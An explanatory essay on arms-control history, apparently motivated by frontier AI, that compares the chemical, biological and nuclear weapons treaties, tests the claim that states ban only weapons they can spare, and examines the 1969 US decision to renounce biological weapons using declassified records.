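# Why chemical and biological weapons were banned for everyone and nuclear weapons were not: military usefulness and the case of frontier AI

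## What do the biological, chemical and nuclear treaties forbid, and to whom?

Governments usually class chemical, biological and nuclear weapons together as "weapons of mass destruction", but international law treats them differently. Chemical weapons harm by poison, and biological weapons by disease or by toxins, the poisons that living things make. Nuclear weapons use the energy released by splitting or fusing atoms. Two treaties forbid all their members to own chemical or biological weapons, while the main nuclear treaty forbids nuclear weapons to all but five of its members. This difference now comes up in arguments about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because there too the question is whether powerful states would accept a common ban on something useful to them.

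An *equal ban* is a treaty that forbids every member, on the same terms, to possess a weapon. A *two-tier treaty* lets some members keep a weapon that it forbids to the others.

### Five treaties in order of date

The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but it does not stop its members from making, storing or improving them. Governments signed it on 17 June 1925, after the gas warfare of the First World War, and it came into force in February 1928. Earlier treaties had already condemned poison gas in war. According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), the signatories accepted that prohibition and extended it to "bacteriological methods of warfare". AMPEID's *Geneva Protocol* lists 146 members.

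The promise also bound members only "as between themselves", so a member at war with a non-member owed that enemy nothing under the text. Some states narrowed it further through reservations, which are statements limiting what a state accepts when it joins. Britain reserved the right to ignore the Protocol if its enemies ignored it in wartime, according to the archive page *Geneva Protocol, 17 June 1925*, and the United States and Japan had not ratified the Protocol by the Second World War. A state with a reservation like Britain's had in effect promised only not to use the banned weapons first, and it could keep a stockpile for *retaliation in kind*, meaning answering an attack with the same type of weapon.

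The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids most of its members, but not all, to possess nuclear weapons. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone. All other members promise not to receive or build them, and they accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) meant to give timely warning if a country diverts civilian nuclear material to explosives. In exchange, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. China and France joined only in 1992, as MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* notes, three years before the members extended the treaty indefinitely. Four other countries have nuclear weapons: India,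 Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Under Article VI of the NPT, every member, including the five nuclear-weapon states, promises "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The physicist Panofsky (1998) pointed out in *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* that this promise has no defined deadline.

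The five hold their weapons lawfully only in the sense that no treaty they have accepted forbids them to own the weapons. The NPT doesn't forbid them an arsenal, but no clause grants them a right to one either. Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* reports that supporters of a nuclear ban call this lack of a prohibition a "legal gap". The International Court of Justice found, by eleven votes to three, no comprehensive and universal prohibition on the threat or use of nuclear weapons in its 1996 advisory opinion, which Panofsky summarises. The Court also said, on a seven-to-seven vote, that use would generally break the law of war, but that it could not settle the case of a state fighting for its survival.

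The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) followed in 1972, three years after the United States had renounced its own biological weapons, and entered into force in March 1975. It was the first treaty among many states to ban a whole category of these weapons, and it binds all members equally. Members promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or any equipment for using them in war. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may hold a dangerous germ to make a vaccine but not to attack someone. This lets the ban cover agents that nobody had thought of in 1972, but it also means that an outsider can't identify a violation from the germ alone. The text doesn't list use among the forbidden acts, since the 1925 Protocol already dealt with that, and it doesn't forbid research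 on defences.

The BWC has no inspectorate and lacks *verification*, the means by which members check that others obey a treaty. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the United Nations Security Council. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto an investigation there, as Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* explains. (They are also the five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT.) The Council has never opened an investigation. Members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports on their high-security laboratories, defence research and unusual outbreaks. In the 1990s they began to negotiate a binding protocol with stronger measures, but those talks stopped in 2001. A newer working group was still negotiating its draft report in August 2026, with a December deadline, according to CBW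 Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

The Biological Weapons Convention still has nearly universal membership. The *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 members. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed without ratifying, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. The guide estimates that Chad would pay 64 dollars towards the treaty's costs if it joined, which gives some idea of how small the treaty's administration is. CBW Events credits the Convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many feared. That may be right, but the low number of known programmes could also mean that few states wanted the weapons in the first place.

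The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in April 1997, again made possession illegal for all members, this time with inspections. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, an overview by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, lists development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, retention, transfer and use among the forbidden acts. Members must also destroy any chemical weapons they already have and the factories that made them.

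OPCW's *Article IV* sets out the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for destroying stockpiles. A new member declares what it holds and immediately opens the storage sites to inspectors. From then on, the weapons may leave those sites only for a destruction plant, which inspectors also monitor. Destruction must begin within two years of the Convention's entry into force and end within ten, with a detailed plan before each yearly stage and a report after it. The owner pays for both destruction and verification. The Convention, which has 193 members, also controls certain chemicals with civilian uses. A member that doubts another's compliance can request a surprise "challenge inspection", "any time, anywhere", which the other has no right to refuse.

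The fifth treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), applies the same principle to nuclear weapons. At a United Nations conference on 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for it, with one against and one abstention. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to UNODA. It bans possession, use and the threat of use for every member. A nuclear-armed state could join, but it would have to give up its arsenal under the supervision of an international authority which, in the treaty text printed in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), is to "negotiate and verify the irreversible elimination" of weapons programmes. By November 2026, Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counted 101 of the world's 197 states as members or signatories. None of the nine nuclear-armed states was among them, so the treaty does not bind them.

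| Treaty | Opened / in force | What it bans | Whom it binds | Verification | Membership in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | 1925 / 1928 | Use of chemical and biological weapons in war | Members, towards one another; some reserved a right to retaliate | None | 146 |
| NPT | 1968 / 1970 | Acquiring nuclear weapons; passing them on | All members except five may not own them; the five may not pass them on | IAEA safeguards in the states without weapons | About 190, depending on how one counts North Korea |
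| BWC | 1972 / 1975 | Developing, making and owning biological weapons | All members equally | No inspectorate; yearly reports, complaints to the Security Council | 189 |
| CWC | 1993 / 1997 | Developing, making, owning and using chemical weapons | All members equally | Inspections, destruction deadlines, challenge inspections | 193 |
| TPNW | 2017 / 2021 | Developing, making, owning, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons | All members equally; no nuclear-armed state belongs | IAEA safeguards; an authority to verify disarmament if an armed state joins | 101, signatories included |

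### What it means for a weapon to be useful

Explanations of this pattern often rely on each weapon's *military utility*, meaning how much it helps the state that holds it to fight battles, deter attacks or coerce others. A weapon can be good at one of these and poor at the rest.

Armies use weapons on the battlefield to destroy forces, hold ground or deny it to an enemy. Panofsky judged chemical weapons relatively ineffective for these purposes and biological weapons uncertain. He reasoned that a commander can't count on the result of either without knowing how well the other side has protected itself, and that biological weapons also take days to work.

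*Deterrence* means preventing an attack by threatening a response so harmful that the attack wouldn't be worth it. A weapon can deter for decades without being fired, which makes its usefulness very hard to measure, because the evidence of success is the absence of an attack. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq fired missiles at Israel but put no chemical warheads on them. The American secretary of state, James Baker, had threatened Iraq with "all possible means" if it used chemical or biological weapons, and some Israeli spokesmen later credited Israel's own nuclear potential for Iraq's restraint. But Baker's warning also covered the burning of Kuwait's oil fields, and Iraq burned them anyway. Panofsky, who describes the episode, adds that Saddam Hussein had good reason to fear non-nuclear responses too, so it is unclear how much nuclear weapons contributed. Some governments deny that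 nuclear deterrence works at all. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the members of the TPNW, meeting in New York in December 2026, adopted a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence".

Coercion uses threats to make an opponent do something, such as pull troops back from a disputed border or drop an alliance, while deterrence uses them only to keep an opponent from acting. The same missile can serve both purposes, but it may work better for deterrence, because a threat to retaliate is easier to believe than a threat to start a war over a border post.

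How much a state would lose by giving up a weapon depends on both the weapon's utility and what other weapons the state has. A weapon's *added value* is the part of its utility that the state's other weapons do not already supply. A weapon is *redundant* if another weapon in the same arsenal already performs its tasks.

Suppose a country guards a narrow strait with old shore guns that would stop six of every ten hostile ships. It then buys anti-ship missiles that would stop nine in ten, and the one ship that gets past the missiles would also get past the guns. The guns' utility hasn't changed, because they would still stop six ships in ten on their own. But their added value is now zero, because the strait is just as safe without them. The country could sign a treaty banning shore guns without weakening its defence. If the guns would stop half of the ships that the missiles miss, their added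 value would be half a ship in ten. A poorer neighbour with the same guns and no missiles would lose its whole defence by signing. A weapon's added value depends on the rest of the arsenal, so two states can reasonably reach opposite decisions about the same treaty.

### The most destructive class is the least prohibited

If states banned weapons in order of the harm they do, they would have banned nuclear weapons first. According to Panofsky, nuclear weapons can multiply the explosive power of a military payload by up to a million, and a one-megaton warhead over a large city would leave little standing or alive within five miles. Chemical weapons are many orders of magnitude less lethal for the same weight, so Panofsky thought it misleading to class them as weapons of mass destruction.

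Biological weapons are harder to rank. Weight for weight, their potential lethality might rival that of nuclear weapons, but that estimate assumes conditions an attacker doesn't control, such as the weather. Writing in 1998, Panofsky stressed that there was no operational experience with them and only limited test data, and he already saw biotechnology adding to the list of dangerous agents. The ranking therefore depends more on what each weapon has been shown to do reliably than on its worst imaginable effects.

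Defence widens the gap between nuclear weapons and chemical and biological ones. Masks and protective clothing work quite well against chemical and biological attack, and vaccines can help if the defender knows which agent to expect. No comparable protection exists against a nuclear explosion. In the Second World War, British air defences shot down about one in ten attacking aircraft, which was enough to cut a German unit to a third of its strength after ten raids, and London survived. The same rate would be worthless against nuclear weapons, because a single large warhead that got through would destroy most of the city.

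Yet nearly every state has renounced biological and chemical weapons, whose effects are more limited or doubtful, while nuclear weapons, whose effects nobody doubts, remain lawful for the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Panofsky called this arrangement "illogical and discriminatory" and wanted governments to explore extending the ban to nuclear weapons. But in the same article he wrote that biological and chemical weapons have "limited military utility", which makes the arrangement look less illogical than he thought.

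## What exactly is the claim that states ban only weapons they can spare?

Panofsky's remark about "limited military utility" is part of an old argument that governments agree to give up a weapon when they lose little by doing so. Lawyers and arms-control researchers have argued this for about a century, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. The readings range from one that a single counterexample would disprove to one that would fit almost any history.

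### Royse's rule

*Aerial Bombardment and the International Regulation of Warfare* (Royse, 1928) contains the classic statement of the claim: "a weapon will be restricted in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". Royse based this conclusion on the records of the 1899 and 1907 peace conferences at The Hague, where governments tried to write rules of war. The delegates left alone the high-explosive shells, mines and torpedoes that their forces relied on. They condemned expanding bullets and the dropping of explosives from balloons, which at the time drifted with the wind. When Austria tried to bomb Venice with small balloons in 1849, the wind carried them back over the Austrian lines.

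Restrictions could also disappear once a weapon became useful. In 1868 governments banned small explosive bullets, which no army was then using against troops. The First World War showed how well such bullets worked in air combat, and in 1923 a commission of jurists permitted them in its draft rules for air warfare. According to *International Law and Totalitarian War*, an article from the Second World War, governments could agree to prohibit bombing from the air in 1907 because military men thought it unimportant, but they could not agree after the First World War had shown what it could do. Even the 1907 rule was weak, because Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it.

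Royse expected the rules of war to restrict a weapon only if it was obsolete, if restricting it put no state at a disadvantage, or if it wasn't vital to anyone's forces. Poisoned arrows, for example, were obsolete. Rules on the treatment of the wounded helped both sides equally. Gas shells were not vital in 1899 because nobody had yet made a working one.

Whether a state accepted a ban depended largely on what it would lose. In 1856 the United States refused to join a ban on privateers, private ships that a government licensed to seize enemy merchant vessels. The American navy was small, and privateers partly made up for that. Royse notes that the United States accepted the ban as its navy grew. With new warships, privateers added less to its naval strength.

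Governments divided over submarines in the same way. In 1899 Britain and Germany, which had large fleets, were willing to outlaw submarine torpedo boats if everyone else agreed. Smaller naval powers refused because the boats gave them a cheap defence against those fleets. Britain sought a ban again at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, but France, backed by the other delegations, blocked it.

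Royse's evidence has a weakness, though, because it is easy to call a weapon ineffective once a conference has banned it. Royse counted the expanding bullet as inefficient because it was inaccurate at the ranges of European battles, but the British delegate in 1899, General Sir John Ardagh, had argued for keeping it in colonial wars, where he said ordinary bullets failed to stop a charging enemy. Testing the rule requires knowing what governments thought of a weapon before they decided whether to ban it. Otherwise, the ban may influence the same judgment of usefulness that is supposed to explain it.

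Royse allowed for one restraint besides usefulness, "social sanction", meaning the pressure of world opinion and accepted standards of conduct. It could rule out massacring prisoners, for example, but Royse thought it was weak and that wartime propaganda could stretch it at will.

### Later lists of factors

Later researchers have kept usefulness as the central factor and added others. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, listed six qualities of a weapon that make states accept or resist legal limits on it. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, identified eight traits of successful bans to judge whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work.

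Scharre and Lamberth built on both lists in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), dividing the factors into desirability and feasibility. The desirability of arms control depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its "perceived horribleness", which covers the injuries it causes, whether it strikes civilians indiscriminately, and whether it could upset political order or make a crisis more dangerous. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply, whether they can verify that others comply, and how many states must take part. Scharre and Lamberth add that agreements tend to build on earlier ones. They think a ban on all military AI is infeasible but limits on some uses are possible.

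A dash in the table means that a factor isn't on that list.

| Factor | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the weapon works | Effectiveness: strong resistance to limits | Ineffective weapons are easier to ban | Military value: the most important influence on desirability |
| Whether something else could do the job | Counted under effectiveness | Other means make a ban easier | Counted under military value |
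| Injuries | Medical compatibility: weapons whose wounds doctors can treat resist limits | Unnecessary suffering: little direct effect | Part of horribleness |
| Indiscriminate effects | – | Help the case, but states often dispute them | Part of horribleness |
| Newness | Novelty: mixed record | – | – |
| Wide use by armed forces | Deployment: resists bans, less so limits on use | – | – |
| Threat to the existing order | Disruptiveness: strong resistance | – | Part of horribleness |
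| Public opinion | Notoriety: makes limits easier | Public concern and campaigns help, but don't decide | – |
| Earlier rules | – | Help, unless technology has made the weapon more useful | Help |
| Wording | – | Clear and narrow terms help | Clarity helps |
| Ability to comply | – | – | Essential |
| Verification | – | – | Essential, though it need not be formal |
| Participation | – | Commitment of enough states, including those with the weapon | Easier when fewer states must agree |

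All three put effectiveness at or near the top. They disagree most clearly about weapons that threaten to overturn the existing order. Scharre and Lamberth treat that threat as a reason for states to want a ban, while Watts treats it as a sign that a ban will fail. Both views can be right, because Scharre and Lamberth describe why powerful states seek bans and Watts describes what happened when they did. Britain wanted to ban submarines because they threatened its fleet, which is also why other navies wanted them.

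They also disagree about suffering. Crootof points out that supporters of nearly every modern campaign for a ban have said the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, so the argument does little to explain why some campaigns succeeded and others failed. Scharre and Lamberth treat horribleness as the main factor weighing against military value. But they also judge nuclear weapons more horrible than chemical ones and say that nuclear weapons have survived because they are uniquely effective, so a high enough military value can evidently outweigh almost any horror.

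None of these lists is limited to equal bans on possession. Watts includes rules that only limit how armies use a weapon. Crootof counts a ban as successful only if states adopt it and use the weapon less, while Scharre and Lamberth count any restraint in behaviour, even without a treaty. Giving up a stockpile is a bigger sacrifice than promising not to use it, which is what members of the Geneva Protocol promised, so the history of limits on use probably makes equal bans look easier to achieve than they are.

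### Three versions of the claim

The phrase "states ban only weapons they can spare" could mean any of three things.

**Low utility is necessary.** On this version, states accept an equal ban only on weapons they can do without. Royse came close to this view in writing that no effective weapon in modern history had "been voluntarily curbed to the disadvantage of the Power possessing the weapon". One clear case would be enough to refute it, if a state had a weapon, believed nothing else in its arsenal could do the same job, and still accepted and obeyed an equal ban.

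Crootof thinks chemical weapons are an exception to the rule that effective weapons escape bans, because they had proved useful in many situations yet the ban on them is among the more successful. Scharre and Lamberth agree that they have some value, since even the threat of gas makes enemy troops fight in masks, which restrict their view, breathing and aim. Watts, by contrast, says chemical weapons never seemed to offer enough military advantage.

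But a useful weapon can still be redundant. Lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, banned in 1995, would disable enemy soldiers, but so would lasers that dazzle them temporarily, which the ban doesn't cover. Refuting the necessary version therefore requires showing that chemical weapons had *added value* for a state that gave them up, not just that they worked. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines doesn't settle the matter either, because the United States, Russia and China, three of the states that had invested most in mines, stayed outside it.

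**Low utility is sufficient.** On this version, states ban a weapon for everyone whenever they can spare it. But states never banned many useless weapons, which refutes the claim. Royse mentions chain-shot and red-hot cannonballs, which explosive shells replaced long before anyone questioned whether the older weapons were lawful. An obsolete weapon usually disappears without a treaty, because nobody has a reason to seek a ban on a weapon that threatens no one.

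The sufficient version is more plausible if it covers only weapons that governments have negotiated about. It would then be false if talks collapsed over a weapon that every government in them thought it could spare. Scharre and Lamberth warn that this could happen, since a ban can fail even when it is desirable and feasible. None of these authors defends the sufficient version.

**Low utility makes a ban more likely.** Royse's "more or less" fits this version, and so do the later accounts. Watts says states have "rarely" given up a truly effective weapon, and Scharre and Lamberth call it "oversimplified" to say they never do. No single case can refute a claim about likelihood. A proper test would rate many weapons by their added value, using only what governments believed before any ban, and then check whether the dispensable ones were banned more often. The claim would fail if they were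 not, or if another factor, such as ease of verification, explained the whole difference.

Nobody in this literature has run such a test. Crootof says that her list is neither complete nor weighted. Scharre and Lamberth have compiled more than forty historical attempts at arms control, with the motive and outcome of each, but their table doesn't rate the weapons' military value. It also includes only weapons that somebody tried to control, so it leaves out weapons too useless to bother controlling and weapons so useful that nobody thought of proposing controls. Those are the two ends of the scale of military usefulness that the claim is about.

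Another difficulty for every version of the claim is that governments' opinion of a weapon can change, partly because of the rules against it, so its usefulness isn't fixed.

### The trade-off as an inequality

Whether a state should accept an equal ban depends on its rivals as well as on its own weapon. The state has to consider what they could do with theirs, and whether they would really give them up. The following inequality is only an illustration of how these things fit together. None of the authors above uses it, and all the numbers are invented. A state prefers an equal ban to a world in which everyone keeps the weapon when

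**H > B + pL**

- *H* is the harm it expects from its rivals' weapons, leaving out the harm that its own weapons prevent.
- *B* is the added value of its own weapon. This doesn't include protection against the same weapon in rivals' hands, because *H* already allows for that.
- *p* is the chance that a rival cheats on the ban without detection.
- *L* is the loss the state suffers if that happens.

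If everyone keeps the weapon, the state gains *B* and suffers *H*, for a net value of *B* − *H*. Under a ban it has neither the benefit nor the harm, but it risks secret cheating, for a net value of −*pL*. The ban is better if −*pL* is greater than *B* − *H*, which rearranges to the inequality above. This assumes that the state itself obeys the ban and that, when it detects cheating, it does so early enough to avoid a loss.

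| Case | B | H | p | L | B + pL | Better for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, state with nuclear weapons | 1 | 5 | 0.3 | 4 | 2.2 | Equal ban |
| Biological weapons, state without nuclear weapons | 4 | 8 | 0.3 | 15 | 8.5 | Everyone keeps them |
| Nuclear weapons | 50 | 60 | 0.1 | 200 | 70 | Everyone keeps them |

The nuclear-armed state should accept a ban on biological weapons, because 5 is more than 2.2. This holds even though the state thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival will cheat undetected. Verification hardly matters to this state, because even if secret cheating were certain, *B* + *pL* would rise only to 5, and the state would be no worse off with the ban than without it.

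The same state without nuclear weapons should refuse. Nuclear weapons make a biological ban easier to accept. They lower *B* because they already provide the threat of mass destruction that the state might have wanted from biological weapons. They also lower *L* because a state that discovers the cheating when it is attacked can still threaten nuclear retaliation.

Nuclear weapons also lower *H*, because the threat of nuclear retaliation discourages rivals from attacking with biological weapons. In the table, the drawbacks of the ban fall by more than *H* does, but they needn't. If nuclear weapons deterred every biological attack, *H* would be close to zero and the state would have little reason to want a treaty.

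In the nuclear case, 60 is less than 70, so the state should refuse the ban. But because *H* is greater than *B*, the state would give up its nuclear weapons if it could be sure that everyone else had done the same. It refuses because of the 10% chance of losing 200. If inspectors could get that chance below 5%, the state should accept the ban. If *B* were more than 60, the state should refuse even if inspections were perfect.

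So a state can refuse a ban because the weapon is too useful, or because a rival's secret stockpile would be too dangerous. Watts gives both reasons for the nuclear powers' attitude. These states see their nuclear weapons as able to win wars, or as the only effective deterrent against an enemy's nuclear weapons. A weapon useful only for deterring weapons of the same kind has a *B* of zero, but a state might still be afraid to give it up. For example, if *B* = 0, *H* = 5, *p* = 0.3 and *L* = 20, the right-hand side is 6 and the state should refuse.

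In this model, low added value is neither necessary nor sufficient for a ban, although lowering *B* always makes a ban more attractive if nothing else changes. These results follow from how the inequality is built and aren't evidence about real governments. The inequality also has no term for moral revulsion. *H* counts only harm to the state itself, so the left-hand side would need another term to represent a government that disliked what its own weapon did to other people.

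The inequality has to hold for every state whose refusal would wreck the treaty. For submarines, it may well have held for Britain, but it didn't for France. This is one reason Scharre and Lamberth expect agreements to be easier when fewer states have to join. Their other feasibility factors mostly affect *p*, since cheating is harder to hide when the rule is clear and compliance is easy to observe.

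A state that rejects an equal ban may still want a two-tier treaty that lets it stay armed. Suppose that 45 of the 60 units of harm in the nuclear case come from other states that the treaty would allow to stay armed, and 15 from states that it would forbid to arm. If everyone may have the weapon, the state's position is worth 50 − 60, or −10. Under an equal ban it is worth −20, because of the risk of cheating. Under a two-tier treaty that everyone obeys, it is worth 50 − 45, or 5. A 10% chance that the forbidden states secretly arm and do their 15 units of harm lowers this to 3.5, still the best of the three. Cheating does the state much less harm here because it has kept its own arsenal.

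The states on the lower tier give up whatever the weapon would have done for them, so they need something in return. One benefit is that fewer of their neighbours have the weapon, and the NPT also offers civilian nuclear technology. Scharre and Lamberth call some export-control agreements, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, "security cartels", because many members have the weapons whose spread they are trying to prevent. They consider the NPT only partly a security cartel, because its stated aim is a world without nuclear weapons.

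## Why did the United States give up biological weapons in 1969?

The American decision to renounce biological weapons is a fair test of Royse's rule because the once-secret papers and minutes behind it are now public. Mauroni (2014) reprinted many of them with commentary in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*.

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, more than two years before any treaty required it, and no other country had to give up anything in return. In the last section's inequality, the harm expected from rivals' weapons, *H*, stayed the same. The United States gave up *B*, the added value of its own weapons, along with any protection they offered against a biological attack. A government would do that only if it thought the weapons added very little or expected a gain that the inequality leaves out, such as less criticism at home, and the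 record contains signs of both.

### From Laird's request to Nixon's announcement

The United States had run a biological weapons programme since the Second World War without a full policy for it. An interagency report from the 1969 review, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), lists the controversies that had made this awkward: accidents in testing, transport and storage, American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and other governments' proposals for new arms control. Most of the trouble came from chemicals rather than germs. Mauroni mentions an incident involving sheep at the army's Dugway Proving Ground and another in which soldiers on Okinawa were exposed to nerve agent.

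Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for a review on 30 April 1969. He told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security assistant, that he was increasingly worried about the programmes, the policy and the government's "public posture". On 28 May, Kissinger issued *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (NSSM 59) (Kissinger, 1969), which ordered a study of the threat, the usefulness of the weapons, the law, the costs, and the effects on allies and public opinion.

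The Defense Department was late with its contribution, and Kissinger moved the deadline from 5 September to 5 October, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The department's leaders also disagreed. Laird's office recommended research for defence only. On 17 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent Laird a paper favouring vigorous research to keep both chemical and biological agents available for attack as well as defence. They also opposed any declaration that the United States wouldn't use these agents first.

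Scientists also advised the administration. Nixon later credited his Science Advisory Committee with helping the study, and Kissinger talked to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague. The two met by chance at an airport, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). Meselson had earlier encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing biological weapons. The Foundation isn't a neutral source on Nixon, and it wrongly reports that he stopped all research. Meselson doesn't appear in the minutes of the two main meetings, so it's hard to tell how much of the officials' reasoning came from him.

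At the first of those meetings, on 30 October, Kissinger went through a draft of the study with officials from the departments. On 17 November he gave Nixon four options. The United States could keep a full biological arsenal, keep only *incapacitants* (agents meant to sicken people without killing them), limit itself to offensive and defensive research, or limit itself to defensive research alone. Kissinger recommended the last option, and every agency except the Joint Chiefs agreed.

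The National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, met the next day. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the biological stockpile and the means to produce more. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, doubted that the weapons had much value for retaliation. Wheeler then conceded that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than chemical ones, and said they would like a minimal defensive research programme. Laird wanted to renounce biological warfare altogether. Before the meeting ended, Secretary of State William Rogers said there was "not really much disagreement".

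Nixon issued his orders on 25 November in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) (NSDM 35). The United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare, including incapacitants, and limit its research to defence, studying offensive methods only as far as defence required. Laird was to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. The government would also support the principles of a British draft treaty against biological weapons. It would keep its chemical weapons, but only to deter or respond to a chemical attack.

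In his public statement the same day, Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. In private, officials had spent much less time on epidemics and had mostly discussed whether the weapons would be useful in a war. Nixon and his officials both raised the problem of control, because a weapon that can't be controlled frightens the public and is also hard for a commander to use.

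### Too slow for retaliation

Before the October meeting, National Security Council staff summarised the case against lethal biological weapons. Nobody could reliably predict the weapons' effects or confine them to a target area, and the weapons took too long to work. The staff also noted the "probable redundancy" of such weapons in an all-out nuclear exchange and concluded that they had "no clearly defined military utility".

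The delay especially weakened the idea that the weapons could deter an attack. If an enemy secretly spread a disease, the victims would fall ill only after an incubation period, and doctors would then have to recognise that the outbreak was deliberate. The government would have to find out who had caused it, prepare its own side for the use of a biological weapon, and deliver the counterattack. Then it would have to wait for the enemy's people to fall ill. DuBridge thought incubation might take two weeks and retaliation two more.

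The government could not retaliate against an attacker it never identified. Laird had said in August that this made the deterrent value of biological research less clear than that of chemical weapons. The council's staff accepted that a secret attack could kill many Americans, but thought that only public health measures and perhaps better warning devices could help, not an American biological arsenal.

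This reasoning relied on the United States' declared policy of not using lethal biological weapons first. Yet nearly all the uses officials could imagine were first uses. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs in October, suggested capturing an island after making its defenders ill. Kissinger asked whether the weapon might kill people who were already weak, and Vannoy acknowledged there would be some deaths. At the November meeting, Kissinger said what the United States had was "lethal to anyone without two nurses". The staff saw a possible advantage in using incapacitants first against an unprepared opponent in the "third world", but judged that the political damage would be too great.

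So the weapons seemed less useful partly because the United States had already ruled out the kind of attack that suited them best. A government willing to strike first and in secret might have valued them more. The National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), the minutes of the October meeting, records Kissinger asking whether the officials would refuse on moral grounds to use biological weapons first, even if they could conceal it. Ronald Spiers of the State Department answered that he could imagine using them first, "almost as a strategic weapon", though he thought the United States would in that case be using nuclear weapons too.

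Officials at these meetings considered biological weapons dangerous. Kissinger expected their main targets to be cities, and Vannoy called them "highly effective on a civilian population". The staff wrote that a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles. Henry Loomis of the United States Information Agency, which handled publicity abroad, said American experiments had shown that the weapons were extremely effective inside some buildings. According to a footnote in the November report, the tests so far suggested that commanders could control the weapons' effects in non-strategic attacks.

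"Useless" is therefore too strong a word for these weapons. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book by Regis, says the programme had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years when Nixon ended it. The trials suggested that the weapons could threaten cities, but the United States could already do that with nuclear weapons. The trials hadn't shown that biological weapons would help an army in battle. Vincent McRae of the White House science office told the October meeting that there was little data on how well they would work even against an island.

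### What the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep

Wheeler told the council that biological weapons were valuable mainly as a deterrent, and that if deterrence failed they would give the United States a modest ability to retaliate. He appears to have meant that without them, the United States could respond to a biological attack only with a massive conventional or nuclear attack, and that a nuclear response could escalate.

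Saving money can't have been an important reason for giving up biological weapons. Agents and delivery systems cost about 7 million dollars a year, and four-fifths of the programme was research and testing. The National Security Council's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* put the cost of preparing for full-scale chemical retaliation at 2 to 3 billion dollars or more. The biological weapons plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production in 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two or three years.

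Wheeler also argued that nobody could check what rivals were doing. Vannoy had told the October meeting that without on-site inspections the United States had "zero capability" to discover whether another country could produce biological weapons. The CIA's representative said that the agency's information on Soviet plans was ambiguous at best. An intelligence estimate reprinted by Mauroni mentions recent evidence that the Soviet Union was developing such weapons, but analysts couldn't tell which agents it might have or in what quantities.

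This uncertainty is a good reason to keep a weapon only if it would help against the hidden threat. Wheeler's opponents thought biological weapons wouldn't, because they were too slow and the United States had other ways to respond. William Cargo of the State Department observed that verification became less of a problem if the United States limited itself to research anyway. His colleague Richard Pedersen added that the United States could then argue for a treaty on the basis of what it would gain. Once the government had decided to give up its own weapons, even a treaty it couldn't verify might restrain others, and the United States would give up little more by joining.

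The only reason the minutes give for Wheeler's change of position is that chemical weapons mattered more to the chiefs. Other facts probably made the change easier. No other agency supported him, and he was defending a small stockpile that he measured in pounds, not tons. Vannoy had already admitted that the United States had no militarily significant quantity of lethal biological agents. The chiefs had also insisted that nobody could design defences without some offensive research, and the option Nixon chose allowed such research. Wheeler gave up mainly the ability to build an arsenal quickly.

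### Did nuclear weapons make them redundant?

At the October meeting, Kissinger asked why the United States would need biological weapons if it was using nuclear ones. Vannoy replied that it depended on how much destruction was wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger then asked how anyone could be sure that an epidemic there wouldn't spread to Eastern Europe.

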